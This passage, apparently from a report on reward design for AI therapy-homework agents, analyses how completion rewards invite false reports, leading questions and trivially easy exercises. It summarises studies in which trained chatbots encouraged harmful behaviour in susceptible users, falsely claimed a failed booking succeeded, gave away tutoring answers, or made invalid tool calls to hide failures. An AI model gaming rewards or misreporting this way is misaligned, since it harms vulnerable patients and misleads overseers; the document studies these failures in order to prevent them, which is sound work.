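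Other teams found smaller gaps between reported and recorded practice. Riley's device counted presses of the rewind button. Over one week it registered an average of 4.5 sessions, while patients recalled 5.12. Hoelscher, Lichstein and Rosenthal hid stopwatches in the battery compartments of recorders and lent them to 21 people with generalized anxiety disorder, who were supposed to practise daily. The participants did 71 per cent of the assigned practice, about five sessions a week.

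Hotz writes that these patients' reports overestimated their practice by 126 per cent. Taken literally, that figure means they claimed about eleven sessions a week when the instructions called for seven. More likely, the reports came to 126 per cent of the measured practice, or about 6.3 sessions a week. Two figures from a later study by Lichstein and Hoelscher, 135 per cent for anxious patients and 107 per cent for people with high blood pressure, also make sense when read this way. Typical exaggeration in these two studies would then be between a tenth and a third, far less than the near-total fabrication in the pain diaries but more than enough to mislead an agent.

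The anxious patients' false reports may also have affected their other answers. Their confidence that they could keep up the practice correlated at .65 with the practice they reported but only at .37 with the practice the stopwatch recorded. The researchers suspected that patients had raised their confidence ratings to match their claims. If Ruth does the same, her false "done" will distort the state as well as the reward. The app will then treat her as a confident user who keeps up with her exercises, and may offer her a harder one.

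The hidden devices can show that a tape was running, but not that the patient was listening or relaxing. They also miss practice without the tape, such as when a patient who has learned the routine does it on the bus, so some of the reports that looked inflated may have been true.

### App logs and what people say now

Apps have replaced cassettes for recording practice, but recent studies seldom compare app records properly with patients' own reports. In *Nonsurgical management of hallux valgus*, a trial on bunions, 43 per cent of patients counted as adherent to their foot exercises according to their diaries, but only 7 per cent according to an exercise app. False reporting may not explain the whole difference, because apps can miss practice. In *Older adults' preferences for, adherence to and experiences of two self-management falls prevention programmes*, some participants had learned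 the exercises by heart and stopped using the app, or practised regularly without logging it. The bunion trial's stronger evidence of false reporting comes from special footwear and insoles, which 57 per cent of patients wore for at least five hours a day according to their diaries, but only 14 per cent according to a temperature sensor.

The most recent comparison found almost no gap between reported and recorded use. In *Engagement With Meditation Apps*, Adams, Davies and colleagues (2026) surveyed 536 people who had used a meditation app within the past six months. They asked how many minutes people had meditated with the app and requested a screenshot of its statistics. Among the 483 people with both figures, the median was 420 minutes by their own account and 465 by the app's, so the typical user slightly under-reported. However, these people knew about the check and could have read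 the answer off the same screen. The researchers had also removed 59 respondents whose screenshots failed inspection. The survey therefore shows that reports can be accurate when people have the true figure at hand and nothing to gain by lying. Those conditions seldom hold when an app asks about an activity such as a lunch.

Other recent work does not settle the question. *Methods for assessing exercise fidelity in unsupervised home-based cardiovascular rehabilitation*, a 2025 review, found that none of its studies reported on the reliability or validity of their measures. A small 2026 trial for frozen shoulder, *Development, Usability, and Feasibility of a Pain-Stratified Smartphone-Based Home Intervention System*, used app logs for one group and weekly self-reports for the other. The app group exercised on 18 of 28 days and the other group on 11.8, but the researchers sensibly declined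 to compare the figures because they were measured so differently.

A designer who treats every mismatch as a lie will sometimes accuse a truthful user, because even a clear mismatch can have an innocent cause. In *Modulating stress and sleep through a multi-compound dietary supplement*, participants' diaries didn't match photographs of their leftover pills. The researchers then discovered that they had sent people slightly different numbers of pills.

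### Why a user might tell a chatbot yes

Hidden records can show a gap between reported and actual practice, but they don't explain it. Hoelscher's team suspected that patients wanted to look good. In one of their studies, patients handed in their diaries every week, and staff praised those who reported enough practice and reminded the others of the target. An app can apply the same pressure more often, and several features that designers add to encourage practice also make it tempting to report exercises that weren't done.

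The most obvious reason to report an exercise falsely is approval. If the app replies to "done" with warm congratulations and to "not done" with "That's a shame", Ruth will notice, and she may prefer the congratulations even if she knows that no one is disappointed. A streak, meaning a running count of days without a miss, gives her another reason. If she misses a day after 23 days, an honest "no" erases the streak, which she could keep by falsely answering "yes".

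Some programmes open the next lesson only after the user has logged the previous exercise. A user who wants to reach the lesson on sleep then has a reason to log an exercise they did not do. Research studies can create the same pressure. In *Yoga-based meditation improves self-regulation and well-being in medical students*, students had to complete over 80 per cent of the practices to be included in the before-and-after assessment, and the instructor judged this partly from the students' own logs. A student who had completed 75 per cent and knew the rule had a reason to report more practice than they had done.

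Guilt is a particular risk in depression. Ruth already thinks she is a burden, and a third "not done" in a row feels like proof of it. She may also just want the conversation to end. If "yes" closes the chat and "no" leads to four questions about what got in the way, "yes" is the quickest way to get to bed at ten at night. This pressure is the hardest to remove because those questions are good therapy.

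Hoelscher's team gave some of their 50 patients with high blood pressure a written agreement that rewarded practice. Those patients exaggerated their practice no more than the others, but they practised less than patients who had the same group training without the agreement. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on honesty.

### Candour with software and with people

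People may be more honest with a machine than with a person. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that it ran automatically and others that a person was operating it. Those who believed it was automatic were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and did less to manage the impression they made. Ruth might find it easier to tell an app than her therapist that she sat in the car again.

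Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. Out of politeness, participants gave it better ratings when the same computer asked the question than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. A homework check is similar, because the app that suggested the canteen also asks whether the suggestion worked.

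The two findings are compatible. People may confess embarrassing facts more readily to software and still avoid telling it that its suggestion failed. Admitting to a missed exercise is partly an embarrassing confession and partly a report that the suggestion failed. Modern chatbots also write far more warmly than the machines in either experiment and keep a record of what the user promised last week, so users may come to treat them more like therapists. A direct test would give people a relaxation recording that secretly counted how often it was played, then have half of them report their practice to a therapist and half to a chatbot. Until someone does this, designers are safer assuming that users will over-report to both.

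### How an agent learns to ask a leading question

Nobody has to program an agent to encourage false reports. Let p be the share of users who really did the exercise, and f the share of the others who say they did. If everyone who did the exercise reports it, the reported rate is

$$R = p + (1-p)f$$

In an invented example, an agent can ask about Thursday with a neutral question ("Did you eat in the canteen, or did something get in the way?") or a leading one ("You managed your lunch in the canteen, didn't you?"). Users get used to one version or the other over several weeks. With the neutral question, 50 per cent practise, and 10 per cent of the rest claim they did. With the leading question, 40 per cent practise, and 60 per cent of the rest claim they did. Users learn that the app will accept a yes, and those who are struggling never get to discuss why.

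| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Really did the exercise | 50% | 40% |
| Others who claim they did | 10% | 60% |
| Reported rate | 50 + 5 = 55% | 40 + 36 = 76% |
| Share of "yes" answers that are true | 91% | 53% |

The agent earns 1 for each yes, so its estimates settle near 0.55 and 0.76 and it chooses the leading question. Its dashboard shows a gain of 21 points while 10 fewer users in every hundred do the exercise. With true practice at 40 per cent, the agent would still choose the leading question if fewer non-doers said yes, as long as more than 25 per cent of them did.

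The agent also learns this faster than its designers can detect the harm. After 100 reports for each question, the 21-point difference is about three times its standard error, which is enough to learn from. Researchers would need verified records of around 500 exercises for each question to see the 10-point drop in true practice equally clearly.

When users say yes so easily, the agent also has less reason to help them do the exercise. Getting one more person to do it adds only 1 − f to the expected number of yeses, because that person might have said yes anyway. The gain is 0.9 with the neutral question and 0.4 with the leading one. A suggestion that gets Ruth into the canteen therefore adds less than half as much to the agent's expected reward if the agent has already taught her to say yes.

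A designer who knows that people exaggerate might try to correct for it by solving the equation for p:

$$p = \frac{R - f}{1 - f}$$

With f at 10 per cent, this formula corrects the neutral question's 55 per cent to the true 50. But the correction works only if the agent does not change f. If the designer measured f before training and the agent has since moved to the leading question, the formula changes 76 per cent to 73, when the true figure is 40.

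### Changing the question

The simplest remedy is for the designer, rather than the agent, to write the question. Every user then sees the same neutral wording, which includes "or did something get in the way?" This blocks the trick in the example, but the agent can still influence the answer through its other messages. For instance, it might learn to write "I'm counting on you" on Thursday morning. If 50 per cent of users still practise, but 30 per cent of the others now feel unable to admit that they didn't, 65 per cent will report practising even when asked the neutral question. It would help to ask the question on a plain form outside the chat, and to tell users that their answers won't change how the chatbot talks to them. However, the agent could then no longer use the answers to plan the next exercise.

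Designers can also remove any penalty for answering "not done." An honest no shouldn't break a streak or keep a lesson locked, and it should lead to as many questions as a yes. A middle answer such as "I got part of the way" gives users who might count a partial attempt as done an accurate way to report it. The agent still gets no reward for a no, because rewarding every answer equally would teach it only to collect answers.

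Some people practise because they would otherwise have to admit that they hadn't, so removing that pressure could reduce practice. Suppose true practice fell from 50 to 45 per cent, and false claims among those who did not practise fell from 10 to 5 per cent. The reported rate would fall to about 48 per cent. The record would be more accurate, with 94 per cent of reported practice true, but fewer people would have done the exercise. Only a trial could show whether a real app faces this trade-off. Either way, an agent free to choose would reject the change because it lowers the reward, so the designer has to impose it.

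Telling people that accuracy matters is unlikely to be enough. In the childhood asthma study, the researchers told half the families that the readings would guide the child's treatment, but those families' diaries were no more reliable than the others'.

It is harder for users to falsely report an exercise when they have to give details about it. Jacob, Beidel and Shapiro put a different code word at the end of each relaxation tape, and patients had to write it in their diaries. The method works because the researcher knows the right word and the patient can learn it only by playing the tape. Hotz reports that the 17 patients averaged 82 per cent of the daily sessions, with no decline during treatment. That is a far better record than in Taylor and colleagues' study, although the patients knew about the check and there was no comparison group. An app could add code words to its own recordings.

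The app can ask who was in the canteen and what Ruth expected to happen, but it can't check her reply. People do invent details, as families did when asthma diaries asked for an exact number every time. A fluent writer can make up a convincing lunch in two sentences, while someone who really went may answer "it was ok". The agent could even supply the details itself by asking "Was Martin at the window table again?", so that Ruth only has to agree.

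Asking for details also discourages true reports. Suppose the extra typing cuts false claims to 4 per cent of the people who didn't do the exercise, but makes one in ten of those who did skip the report. If 50 per cent of users practised, the reported rate is 45 + 2 = 47 per cent. Nearly all of those reports are true, but the agent will undervalue whatever helps people who dislike typing. A reasonable compromise is to ask one open question, "What happened?", after either a yes or a no, which also gives the therapist something to discuss that a tick alone doesn't.

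The evidence from the pain diaries favours asking on the day and recording the time of the answer. An app shouldn't refuse late answers, because a lunch logged on Sunday would then be counted as not having happened. It can accept them and mark them as coming from memory. People also fill in electronic diaries late. In *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations*, people with Parkinson's disease had to enter their condition for every half hour of the day. The more diligent group answered about an hour late on average, and the others more than four hours late.

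Designers could compare these versions of the question in an experiment. *Optimising the validity and completion of adherence diaries* describes a suitable design. The same people use an ordinary and an improved walking diary in turn while a sensor on the thigh records how long they walk. For a homework app, sensors could check some exercises and random audits could check others. Designers should choose the question whose answers come closest to the independent record, even if another question gets more yes answers.

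## When the agent makes homework easier to raise completion

Ruth can answer every question about her homework truthfully and the completion figure can still mislead, because the agent also chooses the homework. If it earns 1 for each finished exercise, it can earn more by setting exercises that are easier to finish. Ruth wants to eat with her colleagues again, and the agent could raise her completion without bringing that any closer:

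- It shortens the task. Ruth stands in the canteen doorway for ten seconds instead of having lunch.
- It avoids exposure and sets a breathing exercise every week.
- It assigns something she already does, such as the evening walk she has taken for years.
- It splits one task into many.
- It accepts anything as done. She writes "I got as far as the corridor", and the agent records a completed lunch.
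- It does the exercise for her. It writes the alternative thought about Martin, and she taps "agree".

A leading question makes Ruth's answer unreliable, but most of these changes leave the record accurate. She did stand in the doorway and go for her walk, so checking whether she reported honestly would not reveal a problem.

Splitting a task into smaller ones raises completion whether the designer counts completed tasks or takes a percentage. Suppose Ruth eats in the canteen in 40 per cent of the weeks when the agent sets lunch there as a single task. The agent then replaces it with five tasks: pack a lunch, put it in her bag, take the bag to her desk, walk to the canteen, and eat there. She does each of the first four 90 per cent of the time and the last one 40 per cent of the time. Her average rises from 0.4 completed tasks a week to 4.0, and her completion rate from 40 to 80 per cent,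 although she eats in the canteen no more often than before.

Avoiding exposure is probably the most harmful of the six, because Pine and colleagues found that homework was linked to recovery mainly in the later sessions, which centred on exposure. People also tend to skip exposure, as many users of the panic app did, so rewarding an agent for completion gives it a strong incentive to drop exposure.

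### One minute of breathing or one step of exposure

In this invented example, the exercise that users complete more often helps them less on average. The agent can assign a one-minute breathing task, which users complete 90 per cent of the time, or an exposure step, which they complete 40 per cent of the time. Completing the breathing task lowers a symptom score by 0.1 points, completing the exposure step lowers it by 0.5, and skipping either has no effect.

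| | Breathing | Exposure step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completion | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Benefit when done | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward for completion | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected benefit | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

The agent's estimates of the completion rate settle near 0.9 for breathing and 0.4 for exposure, so it assigns breathing exercises. Over 20 weeks, its average user completes 18 exercises and improves by 1.8 points. With exposure, the same user would have completed 8 exercises but improved by 4 points.

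The obvious repair is to pay more for harder exercises. Let a completed exposure step earn w while a completed breathing task still earns 1. The agent then prefers exposure when

$$0.4\,w > 0.9, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w > 2.25$$

At a weight of 3, exposure earns 1.2 on average and breathing 0.9, and the choice reverses.

Any weight above 2.25 works for this user, but users differ. Because a completed exposure step does five times as much good as a completed breathing task, exposure is the better choice for anyone who would complete it more than 18 per cent of the time. With a weight of 3, the agent sets exposure only for those who would complete it more than 30 per cent of the time, so people between 18 and 30 per cent get breathing when exposure would help them more. With a weight of 10, the agent sets exposure even for people who would complete it only one time in ten, although breathing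 would do them more good. Only a weight of 5, the true ratio of the benefits, gives the right choice for everyone, and in practice nobody knows that ratio. The example also leaves out any harm a failed exposure may do.

### Who sets the difficulty label

The weight assumes that each exercise is labelled correctly. A language-model therapist could easily write both the exercise and its label, and then the weight gives no protection. If the agent labels slow breathing "exposure to bodily sensations" and gives it the weight of 3, breathing earns 2.7 and again beats the canteen exercise. A much smaller exaggeration would be enough, since any weight above 1.33 lifts breathing past exposure's 1.2.

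An easy exercise labeled as hard earns more reward than any accurately labeled exercise, so training reinforces assigning easy exercises and labeling them as hard. Asking Ruth to rate the difficulty is only a limited fix, because the agent talks to her first and can influence her rating. If it tells her that many people find a minute of stillness surprisingly hard, she may rate it a 6.

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, avoid self-labelling in a reward for tutoring software. They estimate how hard each exercise is from the answers of thousands of students, using a standard model in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between the student's proficiency x and the exercise's difficulty a. The reward is

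$$r = y\,(a - a_{min}), \qquad \text{with an expected value of} \quad \frac{a - a_{min}}{1 + e^{\,a - x}}$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a_min is the difficulty of the easiest exercise available. Failure earns nothing, and success earns more on a harder exercise, so the software should look for the hardest exercise that the student can still solve. For a student with a proficiency of 0 and an easiest exercise at −3, the expected reward peaks at a difficulty of about −0.4, which the student would get right about six times in ten. An agent following this rule would not settle for exercises that people complete 90 per cent of the time when harder ones are within reach.

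An agent free to invent exercises could still lower its own target under this formula. If it adds a trivial exercise at −5, every other exercise earns a bonus for being harder than that one, and the peak moves down to −1.1, where the student succeeds three times in four. Girard and colleagues also say that their reward captures well-calibrated success, not learning.

The method is harder to apply to CBT. Thousands of students get the same algebra problem, so their records can show how difficult it is. But lunch in a canteen is easy for most people and frightening for Ruth, so a difficulty estimate based on everyone's records would be wrong for her. People also leave exercises undone for reasons other than difficulty. A tedious worksheet that few users finish would look hard in the data, and the agent would wrongly get a bonus for it. Difficulty has to come from Ruth's own ranking of what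 she fears, preferably one she made with a therapist before the agent set her any exercises, or from clinicians who decide in advance which exercises the agent can set.

### What trained agents have learned to do

No study seems to have observed an agent learning to make CBT homework trivially easy, but this is only weakly reassuring because hardly anyone has built an agent that could. Huang and colleagues' therapist and Zhang and colleagues' counsellor were not rewarded for homework completion, so they could not have gained by raising it. The evidence for this risk comes from agents trained on other kinds of feedback, including some that held conversations resembling therapy.

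Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft and gave a thumbs up if the chatbot supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot stopped mentioning the harm and began encouraging the behaviour.

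The researchers then made only some users "gameable", so that these users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when gameable users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This suggests that a homework agent might keep assigning exposure exercises to most people but switch to breathing exercises for the few who keep skipping exposure. Those few could be the most avoidant users, who need exposure most. The average difficulty across all users would barely change, so a designer would have to look at each user's sequence of exercises to notice.

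In another of their settings, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed. Users gave poor feedback when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter these lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is the closest of their results to easier homework, because the chatbot persuaded users to give up a task it could not complete. A homework agent that can no longer report a skipped lunch as done might similarly ask Ruth whether the canteen is a good idea in such a busy week.

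Other safeguards also worked poorly. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. However, the users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are.

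*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why training moves in this direction. It shows that training on human preferences increases sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the replies that score highly before training. The same reasoning applies to the breathing example. If the agent starts by setting the two exercises equally often, breathing makes up 69 per cent of the completed ones (90 out of every 130). If each round of training then shifts assignments in proportion to what earned a reward, the odds in favour of breathing grow 2.25-fold each time, and after four rounds breathing makes up 96 per cent of the homework. This can happen without the agent identifying breathing as easy, because most of its rewards come from easy exercises.

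Experiments with real users have produced milder versions of the same problem. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They ran a live test of two versions trained on hearts and one that was not, with at least a million prompts each. The version trained with the greatest weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the share of the chatbot's replies containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the third.

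The lost questions matter more to a therapist than the goodbyes, because a therapist learns what stopped Ruth at the canteen door by asking a follow-up question. One of the paper's sample conversations shows two possible replies to an unhappy user. The reply predicted to be more likely to get a heart offers comfort and a list of resources, while the other ends by asking what is on the user's mind.

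A commercial coding model has learned to avoid hard tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its model on users' responses as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its rate of editing fell until the company changed the reward. The evidence comes from use by real users, but the account is the company's own and gives few figures.

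At another point, Cursor discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. The model then began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted. A homework app could create the same loophole if its designers leave unlogged weeks out of the data to be fair to people who practise without logging it. The agent would then lose nothing when it sets a hard exercise and the person logs nothing. It could also learn to set exposures so vaguely ("try to be a bit more sociable") that nobody can say whether they happened. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures. Counting unlogged weeks as failures would penalise practice that people did but didn't log, but designers can check whether unlogged weeks cluster around one type of exercise.

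### Doing the exercise for the user

Research on tutoring software has most directly measured what happens when an agent does the learner's work. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor a simulated student in mathematics. They rewarded the tutor according to the share of attempts in which the student solved the problem after the conversation, while the student could still see what the tutor had said. They applied a separate penalty when a judge found that the tutor had given the answer away or taught badly in some other way.

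| Tutor | Gave away the solution | Rise in the student's solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
| Trained without a penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

Without a penalty, the tutor produced by far the largest improvement of the four by supplying the answer in nine out of ten conversations. A thought record has the same weakness. If the agent writes "Martin may have been on the phone", the worksheet is complete and well reasoned, but Ruth hasn't practised anything. A judge scoring the worksheet's quality would reward the agent for a sentence it wrote itself.

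Two of the same researchers followed this up in October 2026. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gave the simulated student a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had said, leaving only the student's own words. Giving the answer away no longer raised the reward. Yet a tutor trained on this test alone still handed over the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, with the same measured gain for the student. The researchers argue that training doesn't remove a behaviour that doesn't lower the reward. They had to add a fixed penalty for any conversation containing a handed-over solution or a factual error. For CBT, this means that even a good test of what Ruth has learned might not stop the agent from filling in her worksheets, so designers would have to forbid that as well.

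A second result, more worrying for homework, is that the trained tutor lost the habit of withdrawing support, for example by setting independent work, even though it asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before. Each training conversation covered one problem, so any benefit from independent work would have come after the reward was calculated. The benefit of graded exposure is also delayed. A harder step this week lowers the chance of completion now but makes lunch at noon possible next month. An agent rewarded one week at a time would lose reward for the lower completion and get no credit for the later progress, so it could lose the habit of moving people on to harder steps even if its designers had blocked every trick listed above.

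These students were language models working on mathematics, which is different from a frightened person doing therapy homework. But the mechanism requires only a reward that rises when the agent does the student's work, and nothing specific to mathematics.

### Why therapists also start small

Good therapists set easy exercises on purpose, so an easy exercise is not in itself evidence that the agent is gaming the reward. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxious and Depressed Youth* recommends homework that is concrete, specific and suited to the patient's current skill and functioning, with a backup plan for obstacles. Homework that is too demanding often goes undone. Adolescents treated for depression complete about half of their homework, and the rate tends to fall as treatment goes on. Some in one programme said the exercises took too much time, so a shorter task may be what they need.

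Psychotherapists gave similar advice about homework assigned by a chatbot. In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2025), ten psychotherapists, eight of them still in clinical training, rated 48 conversations in which a chatbot planned activities with simulated patients with depression. They wanted the chatbot to begin with smaller, realistic activities and then adjust the number and type to the patient's mood and activity level. One remarked that a patient who no longer does anything in her daily life can't realistically be expected to carry out the plan.

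The same reviewers also spotted an easy exercise that was wrong. The chatbot had recommended an evening nap, and one psychotherapist objected that the patient would probably just stay in bed. A nap would score well under a reward for completion because it is short, pleasant and almost certain to happen, but for a depressed person it can add to the withdrawal that the treatment is trying to reverse.

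Developers also design agents to assign small tasks. *DMT-CBT* (2026), a counselling system, instructs its homework component to pick an exercise from a set and refine it into a "low-threshold and executable" assignment. *ChatThero* (2025), a chatbot for people recovering from addiction, ends each session with a small task tied to a definite time. It might ask the user to write a three-line coping card, rehearse one sentence of refusal with a particular friend or delete a dealer's number. Deleting a number takes a few seconds but could matter more than a week of diary entries, so an exercise's length is a poor guide to its value.

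Simulated patients are unlikely to reveal when homework has become too small. The psychotherapists mainly criticized the simulated patients for complying too readily and showing very little resistance. If patients like these do exposure as willingly as breathing exercises, an agent trained on them gains no reward by avoiding exposure. It would look sound in testing and could start choosing easier homework only after it began learning from real people.

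### Telling graded steps from trivial ones

A reviewer needs several weeks of homework to tell whether an agent is introducing exposure gradually or avoiding it. One week isn't enough, because standing at the canteen door for a minute could be the start of either. The reviewer can check whether the difficulty rises once the user has managed a step, and whether she gets closer to the situation she has been avoiding.

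| Four weeks of homework for Ruth | Does difficulty rise? | Does she approach her colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen door, coffee at ten, lunch with one colleague, lunch at noon | yes | yes |
| Slow breathing for one, two, five and ten minutes | only in length | no |
| Lunch in the empty canteen, four times | no | she reaches the room but meets nobody |
| Pack a lunch, put it in her bag, take it to her desk, walk to the corridor | barely | no |

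Both checks are necessary. Ten minutes of breathing exercises is harder than one, but it doesn't involve Ruth's colleagues. Eating lunch in the empty canteen is a reasonable first step, but it becomes avoidance if it is still the homework in week four.

Homework difficulty should be based on the ranking Ruth made at the start, which her own forecasts of distress can supplement. People doing exposure homework often rate their distress, for instance from 0 to 100. If Ruth expects a 40 before each new step and the steps keep getting harder, they are graded about right. If she expects a 5 every week, the agent is probably assigning easy homework to raise completion. She has to rate the next step, because her distress at an old one should fall with practice.

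The reviewer also needs the full history. Earlier research cited in *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) found that therapists struggle to keep track of what they assigned, whether clients did it and how it went. An app stores all of this automatically, so applying the test to its records would take fairly little work.

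The treatment plan has to determine what counts as "approach." For a person recovering from addiction, keeping away from a dealer is part of the treatment, and *ChatThero* sets such tasks alongside graded exposure to situations that trigger cravings. The test works better as an audit than as a reward, because an agent trained to pass it could do so by helping Ruth draw up a ranking whose top step is only coffee with a friend.

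### A user who can manage only one minute

Owen, another invented patient, is severely depressed. He spends most of the day in bed with the blinds down and has stopped answering his brother's messages. He can manage only one minute of any activity. The agent could ask him to breathe slowly for a minute in bed, or to sit at the kitchen table for a minute with the blind up. He would complete either one about 90 per cent of the time, so we can't use completion to tell them apart.

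The question about approach can be answered in the first week, before there is any trend in difficulty to examine. Owen avoids being up and having contact with people. A task at the kitchen table passes because it brings him slightly closer to both, which a breathing exercise in bed does not.

A moderate difficulty weight would not push Owen too hard. If he would complete a demanding task, such as lunch with his brother, only 5 per cent of the time, its weight would have to exceed 18 before the agent chose it over the minute at the table. But a difficulty label based on other people's records would class that minute as trivial, although it may be the hardest thing he does all day.

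By week four Owen still manages only one minute. The reviewer should count the harder steps the agent offered as well as those he completed. If the agent offered him two minutes in week two and one message to his brother in week three, and he could do neither, then it was doing graded practice with a very ill person. It would be unfair to fail the agent on a strict reading of the test because the difficulty has not risen. An agent rewarded for completion would assign the same task for four weeks at 90 per cent completion and never offer anything harder, since each failed attempt would lower its score.

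For Owen, the offers have to be rare and gentle, because repeated failure could confirm his belief that nothing will help. If he cannot move past one minute, a clinician should decide what happens next, but the app would have no reason to contact one if its records showed 90 per cent completion. Several of the psychotherapists in Kuhlmeier and colleagues' study doubted that the chatbot could work with severely depressed users, and one wanted an emergency plan that would connect such users with a human therapist.

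## Detecting skill use without intrusive tracking

A reviewer can judge Ruth's exercises week by week only if the app has a record of which ones she did. Ruth may report more practice than she did, and an app that tracked her all day would collect far more information about her life than it needs to check her homework. *Passive sensing* means inferring what people do from phone or wearable data without asking them. It detects some CBT skills fairly well and others hardly at all, and most of the signals it uses also have causes other than skill practice.

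| Skill | What a device can record | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Slow breathing, relaxation | breathing rate, heart rate, stillness | dozing in front of the television |
| Activity scheduling | steps, time away from home, places visited | errands, a hospital appointment |
| Exposure | place, time spent there, heart rate | climbing stairs, good news |
| Reappraisal | wording of messages or diary entries | writing about oneself in the third person |

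### Breathing and relaxation

Slow breathing leaves the clearest physical trace. The chest moves at a regular pace, and at about six breaths a minute the heart noticeably speeds up with each breath in and slows with each breath out. *Assessment of Respiratory Rate and Simulated Apnea Utilizing the PneumoWave Biosensor* tested a wearable sensor on 20 healthy volunteers who breathed in time with a metronome. The sensor's average count was within 0.3 breaths a minute of an observer's. *Implementation of Wearable Technology for Remote Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback* describes a shirt with built-in electrodes that recorded the heart's electrical signal about as well as standard electrodes, at rest and during slow breathing.

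Ruth is unlikely to wear either device to the office. A watch is more realistic, but Ahmed, Petz and colleagues (2026) point out in *SocialPulse* that most smartwatches have no breathing sensor, and that Fitbit and Apple Watch generally estimate breathing rate only during sleep. Detecting muscle relaxation requires another sensor. In preliminary tests of the *Haptic Meditation Enhancement Device (HMED)*, electrical activity in the muscles fell as people relaxed, but measuring it requires electrodes on the skin.

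Even a perfect breath counter can't distinguish practice from rest. The app could address this by measuring only while Ruth plays its breathing guide, and checking whether her breathing or pulse follows the guide's pace. That would verify a guided session at home, but it would miss the three slow breaths she takes in the canteen queue, which are better evidence that she has learned the skill. Researchers often rely on asking people how much they practised. In *Feasibility and acceptability outcomes of the InMe trial*, participants wore a heart-rate watch during the study sessions, but reported their slow breathing practice in the week between on a questionnaire.

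### Activity scheduling

Phones already count steps and record location, so activity scheduling is the easiest skill to track. *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions* (Kim, Bein and colleagues, 2026) followed 75 people with depression, with an average age of 71, through nine weeks of either therapy based on behavioral activation or a comparison treatment. It compared the phone data with changes in participants' answers to a questionnaire about how active and engaged they felt.

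In the therapy group, people who took more steps reported a larger gain in activation, but the link was clear only from day 46 onwards. Time away from home had no clear link to activation in that group. In the comparison group, people who spent more time away from home improved less over most of the first seven weeks. The researchers treat these patterns as hypotheses for later studies because they looked at many days without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

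The phones also recorded activity only when people carried them. An algorithm classified the phone as not carried on roughly half of the recorded days, and Kim and colleagues replaced those days' figures with estimates. That is reasonable in a study of group patterns, but an agent rewarded for steps would be learning from a guess about the patient's activity on about half of all days.

Results were somewhat clearer in younger patients. In *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 38 adolescents who had lost interest or pleasure in things, 13 of whom contributed phone data. In weeks when these 13 visited more places and spent less time at home than usual, they reported more activation and fewer symptoms of depression. Distance from home made no difference. Almost all of these links came from comparing a teenager's weeks with each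 other, and few from comparing one teenager with another. If phone data count toward a reward at all, the app should therefore compare Ruth's week with what is usual for her.

Thirteen people are too few to settle the matter, and even a strong link would leave much of the homework undetected. If Ruth goes for a scheduled swim on Saturday, her phone is in a locker and counts no steps. If she writes an overdue letter on Sunday, the phone records an afternoon at home, which looks like withdrawal. *A behavioral activation mobile application for depression among Korean young adults* reports a pilot study in which the strongest predictor of improvement was taking part in activities that users rated as pleasant. A location sensor can't supply that rating, so an agent rewarded for places visited could raise its score by sending Ruth to shops she doesn't enjoy.

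### Exposure

For an exposure exercise, the app would ideally record where the person was, how long they stayed and how frightened they felt. For some fears, a phone's location data can help, for example by showing whether someone with agoraphobia rode a bus. It can't show whether Ruth went to the canteen, because the canteen is on the same site as her desk and her car, and satellite positioning is too coarse indoors to separate them. She could scan a code at the canteen door and start a timer, which would record the place and duration without tracking her for the rest of the day.

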